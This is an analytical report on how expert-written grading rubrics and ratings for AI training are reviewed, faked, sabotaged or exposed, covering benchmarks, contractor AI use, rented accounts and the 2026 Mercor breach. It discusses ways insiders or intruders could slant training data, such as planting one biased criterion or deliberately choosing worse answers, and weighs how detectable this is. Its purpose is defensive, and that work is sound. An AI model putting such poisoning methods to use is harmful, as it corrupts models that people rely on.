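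One APEX example asks a model to calculate the returns on a private equity firm's purchase of a European distributor of heating and cooling supplies. The first criterion is that the answer "calculates the Net IRR for LPs as 29.79%", with anything from 29.49% to 30.09% acceptable. Net IRR is the annual return that the fund's investors (LPs) keep after the managers take their share. The expert had to model the deal correctly and decide how much rounding error to allow. Another banker can check the number by redoing the calculation in the same spreadsheet.

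A PRBench example from law is harder to check. Prosecutors in New Hampshire charged a man with felony wiretapping for filming a police officer who searched his house without a warrant. The man's lawyer asks for the best pretrial strategy. One criterion reads, in full, "The response mentions State v. Gerring." The expert rated this "Detrimental", so an answer that cites the case loses between 4 and 7 points. The expert presumably considers the case irrelevant or misleading here, but the criterion gives no reason, so a reviewer would have to look up the case and read it.

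The same rubric has an even heavier penalty, labelled "Critically Detrimental", for answers that raise defences such as suppression of evidence or the right to a speedy trial. The author may have wanted answers to focus on the constitutional right to record the police. But another defence lawyer could reasonably keep suppression as a fallback after a warrantless search, so the penalty might reflect either sound strategy or one person's taste.

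### How the weights were set

PRBench assigns each criterion one of six severity levels, from "Critically Important" to "Critically Detrimental", and then a whole-number weight within that level's range. Weights run from −10 to +10, excluding zero. Choosing the level first was meant to make the weights more consistent. Each task has between 10 and 30 criteria, with a median of 16 in finance and 17 in law.

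The guidelines also forbid repetition, so that a model doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. The wiretapping rubric shows how hard this rule is to enforce. At least five of its criteria, worth 7 or 8 points each, depend on whether the officer could expect his words to stay private. They differ slightly, so a reviewer checking them one at a time could approve them all. Adding up the weights by legal issue would show how much of the score depends on that one question.

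APEX scores an answer by the percentage of criteria it meets, so every criterion in a case has the same weight. Mercor cut the average from 29.09 criteria per case in the first version to 14.81 in the extended version, partly by removing surplus criteria from old cases. Medicine cases have the most, averaging 18.39, and banking cases the fewest, averaging 12.17. Shorter rubrics are easier to review, but each criterion now counts for about 7% of the score on average, up from about 3%.

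Tasks in the agent benchmark have only four criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them to pass, as with He and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward. Vidgen and colleagues note that the percentage of criteria met can be more useful for training because it rewards partial progress. Using the percentage would also reduce the effect of one wrong criterion.

### Who checked the work

At Scale, a second expert in the same field reviewed each task, edited it and sent comments to the author. Software checked whether the criteria followed the style rules, and staff read a random sample. Finally, experts who hadn't written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a short reason.

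Mercor's reviewers approved or rejected each prompt before its author started on the rubric, then reviewed the rubric too. They could ask for changes or drop a prompt. In-house AI tools also gave authors immediate feedback. Approving the prompt first helps security because a reviewer can stop a slanted question before anyone writes a rubric for it.

All these reviewers started from what the author had written. For the agent benchmark, Mercor also had experts do 96 tasks, a fifth of the total, from scratch. These experts had neither written nor reviewed those tasks. In 10% of them, they found a minor problem in the prompt, the rubric or the descriptive data that several rounds of review had missed. Mercor applied the fixes to the rest of the set.

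Independent work can also begin when the rubric is written. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two annotators separately write a rubric for each prompt in a benchmark of general chat, coding and science questions. A senior reviewer merged the two rubrics and kept only the criteria on which the annotators agreed.

The published results concern errors and disagreement among honest people. The right-hand column below is therefore an inference from how each check works.

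| Check | Honest error | Idiosyncratic opinion | Deliberate bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software checks the style of each criterion (PRBench) | Finds vague or overloaded wording, not wrong facts | No | No |
| A second expert edits the rubric (PRBench) or a reviewer approves it (APEX) | Likely, if the reviewer checks the facts | Sometimes, but a reviewer may defer to the author | Only if the line looks wrong or odd |
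| An outside expert accepts or rejects each finished line (PRBench) | Likely | More likely, because the expert must say whether the line is justified | Weak against a defensible line, and blind to a missing one |
| An expert does the task from scratch (a fifth of APEX-Agents) | Very likely | Likely, if the expert solves it another way | Fair, if the task is in the sample |
| Two people write separately and only shared lines survive (RubricBench) | Likely, unless both make the same mistake | Very likely | Good against one author, weak against the senior reviewer |

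Deliberate bias is the hardest to catch because a competent insider can write a criterion that some honest colleague would defend. A reviewer who sees it once has no grounds for suspicion. The same preference in ten rubrics by one person would look more suspicious, but the published checks cover one task at a time and don't compare rubrics by the same person. A vendor with good records of who wrote each rubric could easily make that comparison.

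Keeping only what two authors share may also remove the most valuable line in either draft, such as one about a rare drug interaction that only one of the doctors knows about. The method shifts influence from the authors to the senior reviewer, who decides what counts as agreement.

Neither vendor's main account says how many rubrics its reviewers rejected, so nobody can tell whether review was a real hurdle or a formality.

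### How often experts agreed

In PRBench's final check, the outside experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria. If they reviewed the whole set, they objected to about 1,180 criteria, and Akyürek and colleagues don't report what Scale did with those. The acceptance rate is also a generous measure of the rubrics' quality, because accepting a reasonable criterion is easier than coming up with it, and a vote on existing criteria can't measure how many important ones are missing.

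Agreement was much lower when experts used the rubrics. Two experts graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, marking whether each criterion was present. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.589, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the answers met half the criteria, the experts would have agreed on about 79% of the decisions. The best AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of roughly 0.60.

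Even after review, two qualified people often read the same rubric line differently. This makes bias harder to detect, because one expert's dissent is weak evidence of bias when experts often disagree anyway. A reviewer who never tries the rubric on a real answer may also miss that a line is ambiguous.

The agent benchmark's criteria were easier to apply. They are short, and many require only a single figure. The AI judge matched human labels on 98.5% of 747 decisions. This agreement shows that the judge applies the rubric faithfully, but it doesn't show whether the rubric is right.

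Neither project reported how much rubrics differed when two professionals wrote them separately for the same prompt. That comparison would be the best measure of how much a rubric depends on who writes it. A paper from Handshake's AI division offers a hint from medicine. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found that the human-written answers supplied with HealthBench did not score highly on HealthBench's own expert rubrics. They also dropped the chemistry part of ProfBench, another expert-written set, because some criteria were vague and others demanded inconsistent numerical precision.

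### When a model writes the first draft

Having a language model draft the rubrics saves experts' time. Zhang and colleagues tested what such drafts miss by asking judge models which of two answers to the same prompt was better, then comparing the choice with a human preference. GPT-5.1 chose the preferred answer 54.6% of the time with rubrics it had written itself and 82.9% of the time with human rubrics. Across seven models, human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points.

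Giving the models more computing time didn't help much. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. The generated rubrics contained 26% to 54% of the human-written criteria, depending on the method.

One prompt in the benchmark asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that notices the missing rate and asks for it. Under the model's rubric, which rewards correct arithmetic, an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate. Clients pay professionals in large part to notice when a question can't be answered yet.

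The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues chose hard cases, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Their prompts also don't test specialist legal or medical work.

Tkachenko and colleagues provide later evidence on professional tasks. Their system has a model write five draft rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for missing requirements and deletes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one. They tested the generated rubrics by ranking answers from eight models with the generated rubric and with the expert one. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.516 on PRBench tasks and 0.388 on HealthBench, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These were the best results of any method they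 tried, but the generated and expert rubrics often ranked the answers differently.

It is unclear how much of that difference is due to the model, because the paper has no comparison between two experts' rubrics. For PRBench, the drafting model also had the help of an expert's step-by-step reasoning, though it could not see the expert's criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues found that physicians' rubrics and model-written ones performed almost equally well in training. This fits the evidence here better than it first seems to, because their generator was given a reference answer, whereas the models in RubricBench were given only the prompt. The gap seems to depend much on how much expert knowledge the drafting model receives. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model on their generated rubrics, and its HealthBench score rose by 20.5%, but they ran no matching test with the physicians' rubrics.

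They recommend that experts always review and improve the drafts. Handshake sells expert labour, so this is convenient advice, but the correlations support it.

This arrangement shifts influence over the text from individual experts to whoever chooses the model or writes its drafting instructions, because the model writes most of the lines and those choices affect every rubric. The average generated rubric had about 27 criteria after one round of refinement, and an editor may approve that many fluent lines without asking what is missing.

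Machine drafting has one clear security advantage. If the vendor saves the draft, it can see exactly which lines the expert added, deleted or reweighted, and a reviewer can spend most of their time on those. When one person writes the whole rubric from scratch, the reviewer has to treat every line with equal suspicion.

Some teams write rubrics without experts. In *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies drafted criteria for medical questions, and a fourth kept only those that all three supported. In a blind comparison, two medical experts rated the resulting rubrics more clinically relevant than those from a single model. A small model trained on them scored 32.71 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 23.56 to 26.02 when one model wrote the rubrics.

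Neither a contractor nor any single drafting model can plant a line in such a rubric. But an error common to all three drafting models would remain, and the screening model influences every criterion.

### A few experts, thousands of examples

Other projects still use experts but reuse their judgment. Zhu and colleagues mention an earlier project, ClinAlign, that condenses rubrics refined by clinicians into general health principles. The investment firm Vanguard did something similar in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Experts labelled its 100 rewritten search questions and explained their grades, and the researchers turned those explanations into the four shared criteria. Keeping the question's intent counts for 35% of the rubric score, and good form counts for 15%. The researchers then used the rubric in training on about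 79,000 questions.

This arrangement concentrates influence more than any other here, because each member of a small panel helps set the standard for every example. The paper's ethics statement warns that a bias or blind spot in the panel can pass into the trained model and affect which documents users see.

The researchers checked the judge against expert labels. This can show that the judge has captured the experts' view, but it can't reveal a bias the experts share. The ethics statement cautions against treating such agreement as proof of safety or fairness.

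Vanguard's design had another safeguard. The rubric supplied only 15% to 45% of the reward, depending on the run, and the rest came from an automatic measure of whether the search found the right documents. That measure would have limited the influence of a slanted rubric. The gains were nearly the same at all three settings, so a developer could choose the lowest rubric share and lose very little. This safeguard works only where part of the task has a checkable result, and the experiment used general-knowledge questions rather than financial ones.

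Getting a second opinion also takes little work when there are only four criteria to read, whereas PRBench has more than 19,000.

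## Contractors who used AI, faked expertise or sabotaged their work

Reviewers at Scale and Mercor could check only the text of a rubric. They had to assume that the expert the vendor had vetted had written it and was trying to do it well. Reporting from 2025 and 2026 describes contractors who let a chatbot do the work, worked under someone else's name, lacked the degree the job required, or gave bad answers on purpose.

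### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

In September 2026, the technology site 404 Media reported that vendors had removed contractors from OpenAI projects for using AI. The article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), draws on interviews with three contractors and on internal documents. Some of the projects involve more than 10,000 people, according to one of the documents.

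Two of the three contractors said that people had lost their places for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and was almost the only offence that got someone removed immediately. Another contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They had found the job joyless and turned to AI for "a little boost".

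Much of the work Cox describes is rating. A week earlier, in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), he reported on hundreds of contractors who read real conversations between ChatGPT and its users. They summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique several possible replies. The aims of this work include making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as human. Cox doesn't tie the dismissals to rubric writing.

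Mercor had hired two of the three contractors. Its spokesperson told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. The ban therefore seems to cover rubric writers too.

The ban makes sense for rubrics because model-written ones did far worse than human-written ones in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A laboratory that pays a cardiologist for a rubric and receives one written by a chatbot could have generated it itself for a few cents. The provenance record is also wrong, because it names the cardiologist as the author of lines she may not have read closely.

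Cox also raises the risk of model collapse, a decline in quality that can occur when developers train models on text from other models. The concern applies more to written answers than to ratings. A rater who asks a chatbot which reply is better passes on the chatbot's biases, including any bias toward flattering replies that the project is meant to correct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* points out that Cox's reporting doesn't prove that OpenAI's models have collapsed.

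### Judging by the overall pattern

One of the documents that Cox obtained sets rules for contractors who review other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other AI-text detector, because such programs are "not reliable". Instead, they should look at the overall pattern of someone's work and not rely on one clue. If they suspect AI, they mustn't tell the contractor why, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even Grammarly or machine translation.

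The signs they look for include repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots, and work returned very quickly. Contractors also post examples on Slack and ask each other, "Is this AI?" One contractor told Cox that the answer was usually yes.

That answer is only other contractors' opinion. Nobody on the channel knows who wrote the text, so a high share of yeses could mean that cheating is common or that the contractors are too suspicious. The ban on detectors is reasonable if the programs often flag innocent people, but Cox doesn't report any test of whether reviewers are more accurate. Mercor mentioned its own tools, which suggests that a reviewer's suspicion may be only a first step, but the company didn't explain how it confirms a case.

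Keeping the reasons for an accusation secret protects the detection method but makes mistakes hard to correct. People wrongly accused of using AI because they write quickly and fluently and use many dashes can't rebut the accusation if nobody explains it. On Outlier, Scale AI's platform for hiring experts and other AI trainers, a mistake could also cost someone their pay. Outlier's terms let the company delay or suspend payment during an investigation and close an account without notice for any reason, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which relays an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada.

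Reviewers can also detect AI use more easily in some tasks than in others. On Project Lily, each contractor writes a summary and a critique, and a reviewer can check both for signs of a chatbot. When a contractor only chooses between two answers, there is no writing to check. Rubrics fall between these cases. They contain plenty of text, but vendors ask for short, uniform, single-point criteria, so an honest expert's rubric can easily look machine-made.

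### The contractor who chose the worst answer

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies. They said they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating responses, but said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". International Business Times also quotes this part of the interview.

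The only admission of deliberate sabotage in this reporting comes from one anonymous contractor describing their own conduct, and it concerns ratings rather than rubrics. Cox doesn't name the companies whose models the contractor worked on, and nobody has shown that the contractor's choices changed any of those models. The contractor was only guessing about whether hundreds of honest raters would cancel out a dishonest one.

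The account shows that the motive exists. The workers Dzieza interviewed were often angry, but none of those he quoted had acted on it in this way. The fourth contractor disliked the work and needed only to click a button, with no technical skill or outside sponsor.

With ratings, a vendor can at least look for such a person statistically, by giving the same pairs of answers to more than one rater. In an invented example, honest raters agree with a colleague on 75% of pairs. Someone who always picks at random would agree on only 50%, and should start to stand out after about a dozen shared pairs.

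Someone who rates honestly nine times out of ten, and picks the worse answer the tenth time, is much closer to normal:

$$0.9\times 75\%+0.1\times 25\%=70\%$$

Even after 300 shared pairs, this person has only about an even chance of falling below a cut-off of 70%. About 2% of honest raters would also fall below it by bad luck, so on a project with 10,000 people, more than 200 honest raters would come under suspicion. The vendor could collect more shared pairs to get a clearer result, but it would have to pay for each pair twice.

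Rubric writers are harder to check by comparing their work, because two people must first write rubrics for the same prompt. Even then, two honest lawyers would write different criteria, and there is no simple score for deciding how much difference is too much.

### Rented and purchased accounts

A vendor's identity check confirms who opened an account but not who uses it later, and the difference in pay between countries gives people a strong reason to share accounts. Infobae reports that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States who evaluate AI answers, but up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

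AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the resulting black market. Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, reporting for the organisation, joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people traded accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Some sellers offered accounts outright. Other account holders, in rich countries, let people in poorer countries do the work and split the wages with them. To get past location checks, workers used services that made them appear to be in the account holder's country.

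The reporters first posed as "Bartolome", who had a Spanish phone number and identity papers. "Felix", a man with a Kenyan number, asked for Bartolome's details and began opening an Outlier account in that name. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID. Felix said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work.

They next tried to buy an account from "Rehan", who wanted $70 for one that he said paid $35 an hour. At that rate, a buyer would earn the price back in two hours. After they paid, he asked for another $30, then another $50, and never handed over the login, so some sellers in this market are clearly scamming buyers.

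The rentals look more genuine. The reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian, and advertised for people to work on Outlier accounts for 40% of the earnings. Six Kenyans discussed the offer. One of them, "Victor", showed the reporters a Canadian account. He said he had used it the week before and that its owner gave him 50%. He offered work in mathematics, chemistry and biology. Another, "Jonathan", had pictures from an Italian account, with dates and project names. At Rehan's claimed rate of $35 an hour, a 40% share would be $14, more than Outlier's advertised hourly maximum for Swahili in Tanzania.

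AlgorithmWatch never followed a sale as far as a working account, and its evidence for the rentals is screenshots and statements from the workers. Business Insider also found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, according to an extract in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. The large vendors ban the resale of accounts and say they have safeguards against it.

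Victor may well know chemistry, and an impostor in Nairobi who does can write a better rubric than a bad chemist in Toronto. But the vendor doesn't know Victor exists, so it can't check his qualifications or bind him to a confidentiality agreement. If he plants something in a rubric, the provenance record will lead to a Canadian who may never have seen that rubric.

Renting out an account also exposes its owner to pressure. An expert on gig work in South America told AlgorithmWatch's reporters that people there may sell a valuable account to pay off debts. An owner who rents one out has broken the vendor's rules and may have given a stranger their identity papers, which the stranger could later use to threaten them. AlgorithmWatch reports no such blackmail. But when Bartolome refused to send Rehan more money, another member of the group, who knew Bartolome had a Spanish number and ID, invited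 him to join a credit card fraud.

AlgorithmWatch suspects that some of the brokers belong to criminal networks, but it doesn't link any of them to a government. The people it spoke to wanted wages or a quick theft, and none showed interest in what a model learned.

### Scale AI's expert programme for Google

In 2025, soon after Meta bought its stake in Scale, the business magazine Inc. reported on Bulba Experts, an earlier Scale programme that trained Google's AI systems. Techmeme's *Internal docs* credits the story to Sam Blum and identifies the system as Gemini. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts in relevant fields, but Inc. reported that spam flooded it between March 2023 and April 2024, according to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

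In Scale's internal documents, spam meant gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by GPT. A former contributor told Inc. that many of the people doing the work lacked the advanced degrees it required. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work on Remotasks, said there were no background checks or verification of degrees. The manager also said that the team that assigned people once "dumped 800 spammers" into the queue, where they spammed every task.

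Former contractors said spammers often got paid because there weren't enough staff to track them all down. Some who were caught hid their location and came back. Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI-detection program. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects may no longer use such programs.

A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before anything reached a customer. Both accounts could be partly true, since the former workers were describing the work that was submitted and what Scale paid for, while the spokesperson was describing what customers received. Landymore doubts that the safeguards caught everything, but he has no evidence that any particular piece of spam reached Google or changed a model.

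In its memos, Scale also called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Remotasks closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. According to Posada's essay, as reported by Infobae, Scale said it closed them because of stronger security protocols and had given three weeks' notice, then admitted that the Kenyan workers had never received the notice.

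Shutting out a whole country excludes honest workers along with the cheats, and they all keep the skills to do the work. All six people who discussed working for Tudor were Kenyan, and AlgorithmWatch suggests this may be because so many Kenyans had worked for Remotasks before it left the country. If so, the closure moved some of them from accounts in their own names to accounts in other people's names, where Scale was less likely to know who they were.

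Outsiders may have been able to see some of Scale's projects without an account. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* relays Business Insider's finding that the company kept project material for major clients in public Google Docs. Business Insider reviewed 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's work. Anyone with the link could read the documents and edit some of them. If a manual was editable, a stranger could have changed the instructions for everyone on that project.

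Vendors now say they screen applicants more strictly. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. But a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the company rejects the right people. When an applicant on Reddit asked how to pass Mercor's AI interview, some replies came from people with doctorates who still hadn't won a contract and could see no logic in who did.

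### What gave people away

Most of the contractors who were caught were rushing or working in bulk. Those who used chatbots gave themselves away by their phrasing and speed. The spammers on Bulba Experts submitted gibberish and were often paid before anyone stopped them. The fourth contractor's sabotage became known because they told a reporter.

When Tudor asked Victor how he got around the location restrictions, Victor replied that it was all about the quality of the work, and that many people lost their accounts because they submitted poor work. He was trying to sell his services, but the explanation is plausible, because a vendor has little reason to investigate an account that delivers good chemistry work on time.

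Someone who wanted to bias a model could therefore look much like a conscientious contractor. A qualified doctor working on her own account at a normal speed would have no reason to use a chatbot or disguise her location. She could write twenty correct criteria and one that favours a drug company. Most of the warning signs in these cases would be missing, so a reviewer would have to find the problem by checking the medical content of her criteria.

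Closer surveillance wouldn't help much with the doctor either. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed complaints in four European countries, alleging that Outlier illegally monitors more than 900,000 freelancers. Scale called the claims unfounded. According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company said it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud, and that some projects also record screen activity with the worker's consent. Such a recording could reveal that a contractor was using a chatbot or that someone else was doing the work, but it would only show the doctor typing her own answers.

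### The case that the checks work

The same reporting can also support a more favourable view, because many people were caught. One of Cox's sources said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, and the contractor with the termination letter admitted the charge was true.

Outlier's fraud team had some success too. "Mugo", who said he managed a team of Kenyan workers, told AlgorithmWatch's reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He was sure it hadn't detected his location, and couldn't work out what had given him away. Vendors keep their detection signals secret so that people in his position can't work this out. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier said the company had begun banning significantly more people and investigating the account rings on Facebook. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, and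 that it watches for suspicious behaviour in real time.

These checks also make some deliberate attacks harder. An outsider trying to influence a model through dozens of false accounts could lose them all, as Mugo did, and would then have to rely on a few real experts. Deliberate sabotage may also be rare. Thousands of people are tempted to cut corners because they are lazy or poorly paid, but few will risk a well-paid job to make a chatbot slightly worse.

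This is a fair defence of the checks against the problems vendors meet every day. It is much weaker for a competent insider, because a count of people caught doesn't show how many got through. A hundred dismissals could mean that reviewers caught nearly all the cheats or only the clumsiest tenth. A vendor could better estimate how many get through by adding AI-written and deliberately slanted rubrics to its review queue and counting how many the reviewers stopped. Mercor's statement to Cox contains no such figure.

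## The 2026 Mercor breach and the exposure of contributors

The people in those cases either worked for a vendor or pretended to be someone who did. In March 2026, outsiders got into Mercor's systems through free software that the company used, not through its hiring process, and took personal data about some of its experts.

The software was LiteLLM, an open-source library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. Its makers believe the attack on them started with Trivy, a security scanner they used on their code, according to SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. TechInformed reports that someone took over a LiteLLM maintainer's account and published two unauthorised versions on 24 March. The added code collected login credentials from the systems that installed it (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including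 OpenAI*). Programmers download LiteLLM millions of times a day. The malicious code was removed within hours of its discovery, but Mercor says it was one of thousands of companies affected.

Researchers link the malicious code to a group called TeamPCP. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that on 30 March an older extortion gang, Lapsus$, claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor confirmed the breach the next day. It was the first company to admit publicly that it was a victim of TeamPCP's campaign (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). It is still unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, but security researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ and several other gangs.

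### What Mercor has confirmed

When Mercor confirmed the breach in March, its spokeswoman declined to say whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026). The company gave its first substantive answers on 25 June, after an investigation with two security firms, Latacora and Google's Mandiant.

Mercor wrote to the affected contributors that day. According to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data, including the recipient's personal information. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but by its own dates the intruder had access for up to a week and lost it on the day Lapsus$ announced the theft.

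In a public statement, Mercor (2026) said that the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. The company said it had no evidence of fraudulent use and that the intruder had taken no employee data. It also described the effect on customers' information as "very limited", because many customers have contributors work on the customers' own platforms.

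One percent of five million is 50,000 people, and only about 30,000 contributors work for Mercor in a given week, so the subset could include most of the people who currently write rubrics, or hardly any of them. The plaintiff in a lawsuit described in ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* put the number affected at more than 40,000, which would fit Mercor's wording. But the plaintiff filed on 1 April, a day after Mercor's confirmation, and can hardly have had a reliable count.

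Mercor also hasn't published a list of the kinds of personal data the intruder took. The sample letter on the Massachusetts government's website has a blank where each recipient's copy gives the details.

### What Lapsus$ claims and plaintiffs allege

Most details about the stolen data therefore come from the thieves or from people suing Mercor. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that the gang had some real data, but they don't support its claim to have 4 terabytes. The Record reported that claim as only "hundreds of gigabytes".

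The gang listed 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, puts the video and identity documents at about 3 terabytes.

Contributors had filed at least seven class actions by 23 April, PYMNTS reported. They allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Futurism also lists Social Security numbers and addresses. One suit also accuses Mercor of sharing applicants' background checks with partners in violation of federal rules. If that is true, Mercor's partners also hold some contributors' files, which gives a thief more places to steal them from. Another suit, filed in Texas, also names Berrie AI, the company that makes LiteLLM, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

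These are allegations, and Mercor disputes the lawsuits. According to ClaimsHero, a site that recruits claimants, Mercor's agreement with its workers sends disputes to private arbitration. The allegations may therefore never reach a public trial.

| Kind of data | Mercor's public account | Lapsus$'s claims and samples | Plaintiffs and their lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents, Social Security numbers | Confirms theft of sensitive personal data, without naming the kinds | Claims identity documents | Allege both |
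| Interview recordings | No specific answer | Two videos that appear to show contractors with Mercor's AI | Allege it |
| Facial biometrics | No specific answer | No separate sample reported | Allege it |
| Screenshots of workers' computers | No specific answer | No separate sample reported | Allege it |
| Slack messages and support tickets | No specific answer | Samples of both | Say they may be among the stolen data |
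| Source code | No specific answer | Claims 939 GB | Repeat the figure |
| Customers' datasets and project details | "Very limited" effect on customer information | Unconfirmed reports online | Main suits concern personal data |

The last row matters most to the laboratories, but the size of the haul doesn't show whether rubrics were taken, because they take up almost no space compared with video. A rubric with 20 criteria of 150 characters each is about 3 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them would take up 0.3 gigabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of what Lapsus$ claims to have. Rubrics could be sitting unnoticed in a folder of source code, or the thieves might have none.

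### Meta's pause

Meta stopped its projects with Mercor within days, and a spokesperson later told the Wall Street Journal that it was investigating the breach. Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Journal article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*.

Commentators assumed that Meta paused because it feared for its trade secrets. Futurism suggested that laboratories worried most about rivals learning their training methods. That's plausible, but a customer would also pause if it didn't know what had happened, so the pause isn't evidence that anyone stole Meta's project material.

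It is also unclear how the pause ended. In its June statement, Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the past few months. But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, published later, reports that Meta has ended the relationship after a security review. Both can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or if Meta left after the period Mercor described.

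### What stolen personal data could do to a contributor

No source on the breach describes anyone using the stolen data to reach a contributor and influence their work. The discussion below is an inference from the kinds of data involved.

The exposed data would first be useful for finding people. A candidate profile combined with Slack messages could reveal much of what is secret about who works on what, for example that a particular anaesthetist in Ohio has been writing medical rubrics since January. Many contributors already mention Mercor on LinkedIn, but links between names and projects are much harder to find.

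Impersonation would be easier too. Outlier stopped AlgorithmWatch's reporters just by asking for a photo ID. Someone with a stolen passport scan and a recording of its owner answering interview questions would be better equipped to apply to another vendor in that person's name. Replacing the passport would only partly protect the owner, whose face would stay the same.

Pressure is the most serious possibility because it could make even an honest expert tamper with a rubric. Screenshots taken during working hours might show a bank balance, a message to a doctor, or a chatbot open beside a task that forbids chatbots. A consultant may be working for Mercor without telling an employer who bans outside jobs. A stranger who learned any of this could threaten to reveal it unless the expert made a small change to a rubric.

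This is probably rare. An extortion gang with thousands of identities can make money from ordinary fraud without knowing anything about rubrics. Threatening a doctor takes time, and she may go to the police. Someone would have to care enough about changing a model to choose this over easier crimes, and nobody has identified such a person among the buyers or thieves.

Mercor offered affected contributors two years of credit monitoring, which alerts them when their credit file changes. This can catch a thief who takes out a loan in their name, but not a blackmailer. Although Mercor found no evidence of fraudulent use, blackmail could go unreported because victims have strong reasons to keep quiet. In early April, Mercor emailed contributors about an incident, but it did not begin telling individuals what the intruder had taken until 25 June, 87 days after the intruder lost access.

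A contributor who is threatened needs a person at the vendor to report it to, and assurance that reporting it won't end their contract. The steps Mercor has published since the breach concern its computer systems and include neither.

### What stolen rubrics would reveal

If the thieves did get project material, a competitor could learn from it about a laboratory's model as well as how to grade work such as a legal memo. Laboratories often order rubrics only for prompts that their current model gets wrong, so a large set of such prompts is close to a list of the model's weaknesses. The weights given to the rubric criteria show what the laboratory wants the model to do instead.

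Anyone hoping to influence a model would be more interested in the contributors' names. Vendors keep provenance records to trace bad criteria to their authors, and a thief could use the same records to find the people who write the criteria for a particular skill. A project with 300 generalists offers no obvious target, but a thief could single out two pharmacists who wrote most of the criteria on drug interactions, or the only editor of a shared rubric.

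Vendors still need to keep records of who wrote what, because without them nobody could find the other lines written by a corrupt author. A vendor can store the names separately from the rubrics and join them only when someone has a reason to ask. A map of who writes which rubrics would also go out of date quickly, since projects can close within days and contributors move on.

### Theft and tampering

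If an intruder only copies a rubric, the laboratory still trains on the text that the expert wrote, and the theft doesn't affect the resulting model. Security specialists call this a loss of confidentiality. They call it a loss of integrity when an intruder changes a weight or adds a criterion. Such tampering may reveal no secrets, but the judge will apply the altered rubric, and the model may learn from it.

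The same break-in can allow both. The malicious code in LiteLLM collected credentials, and anyone who holds a credential can do whatever its owner could, which may include editing files. Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) lists source code and API keys, which programs use as passwords to get into other programs, among the data that may have leaked. However, the firm was looking for clients, and Mercor has not said what access its stolen credentials gave.

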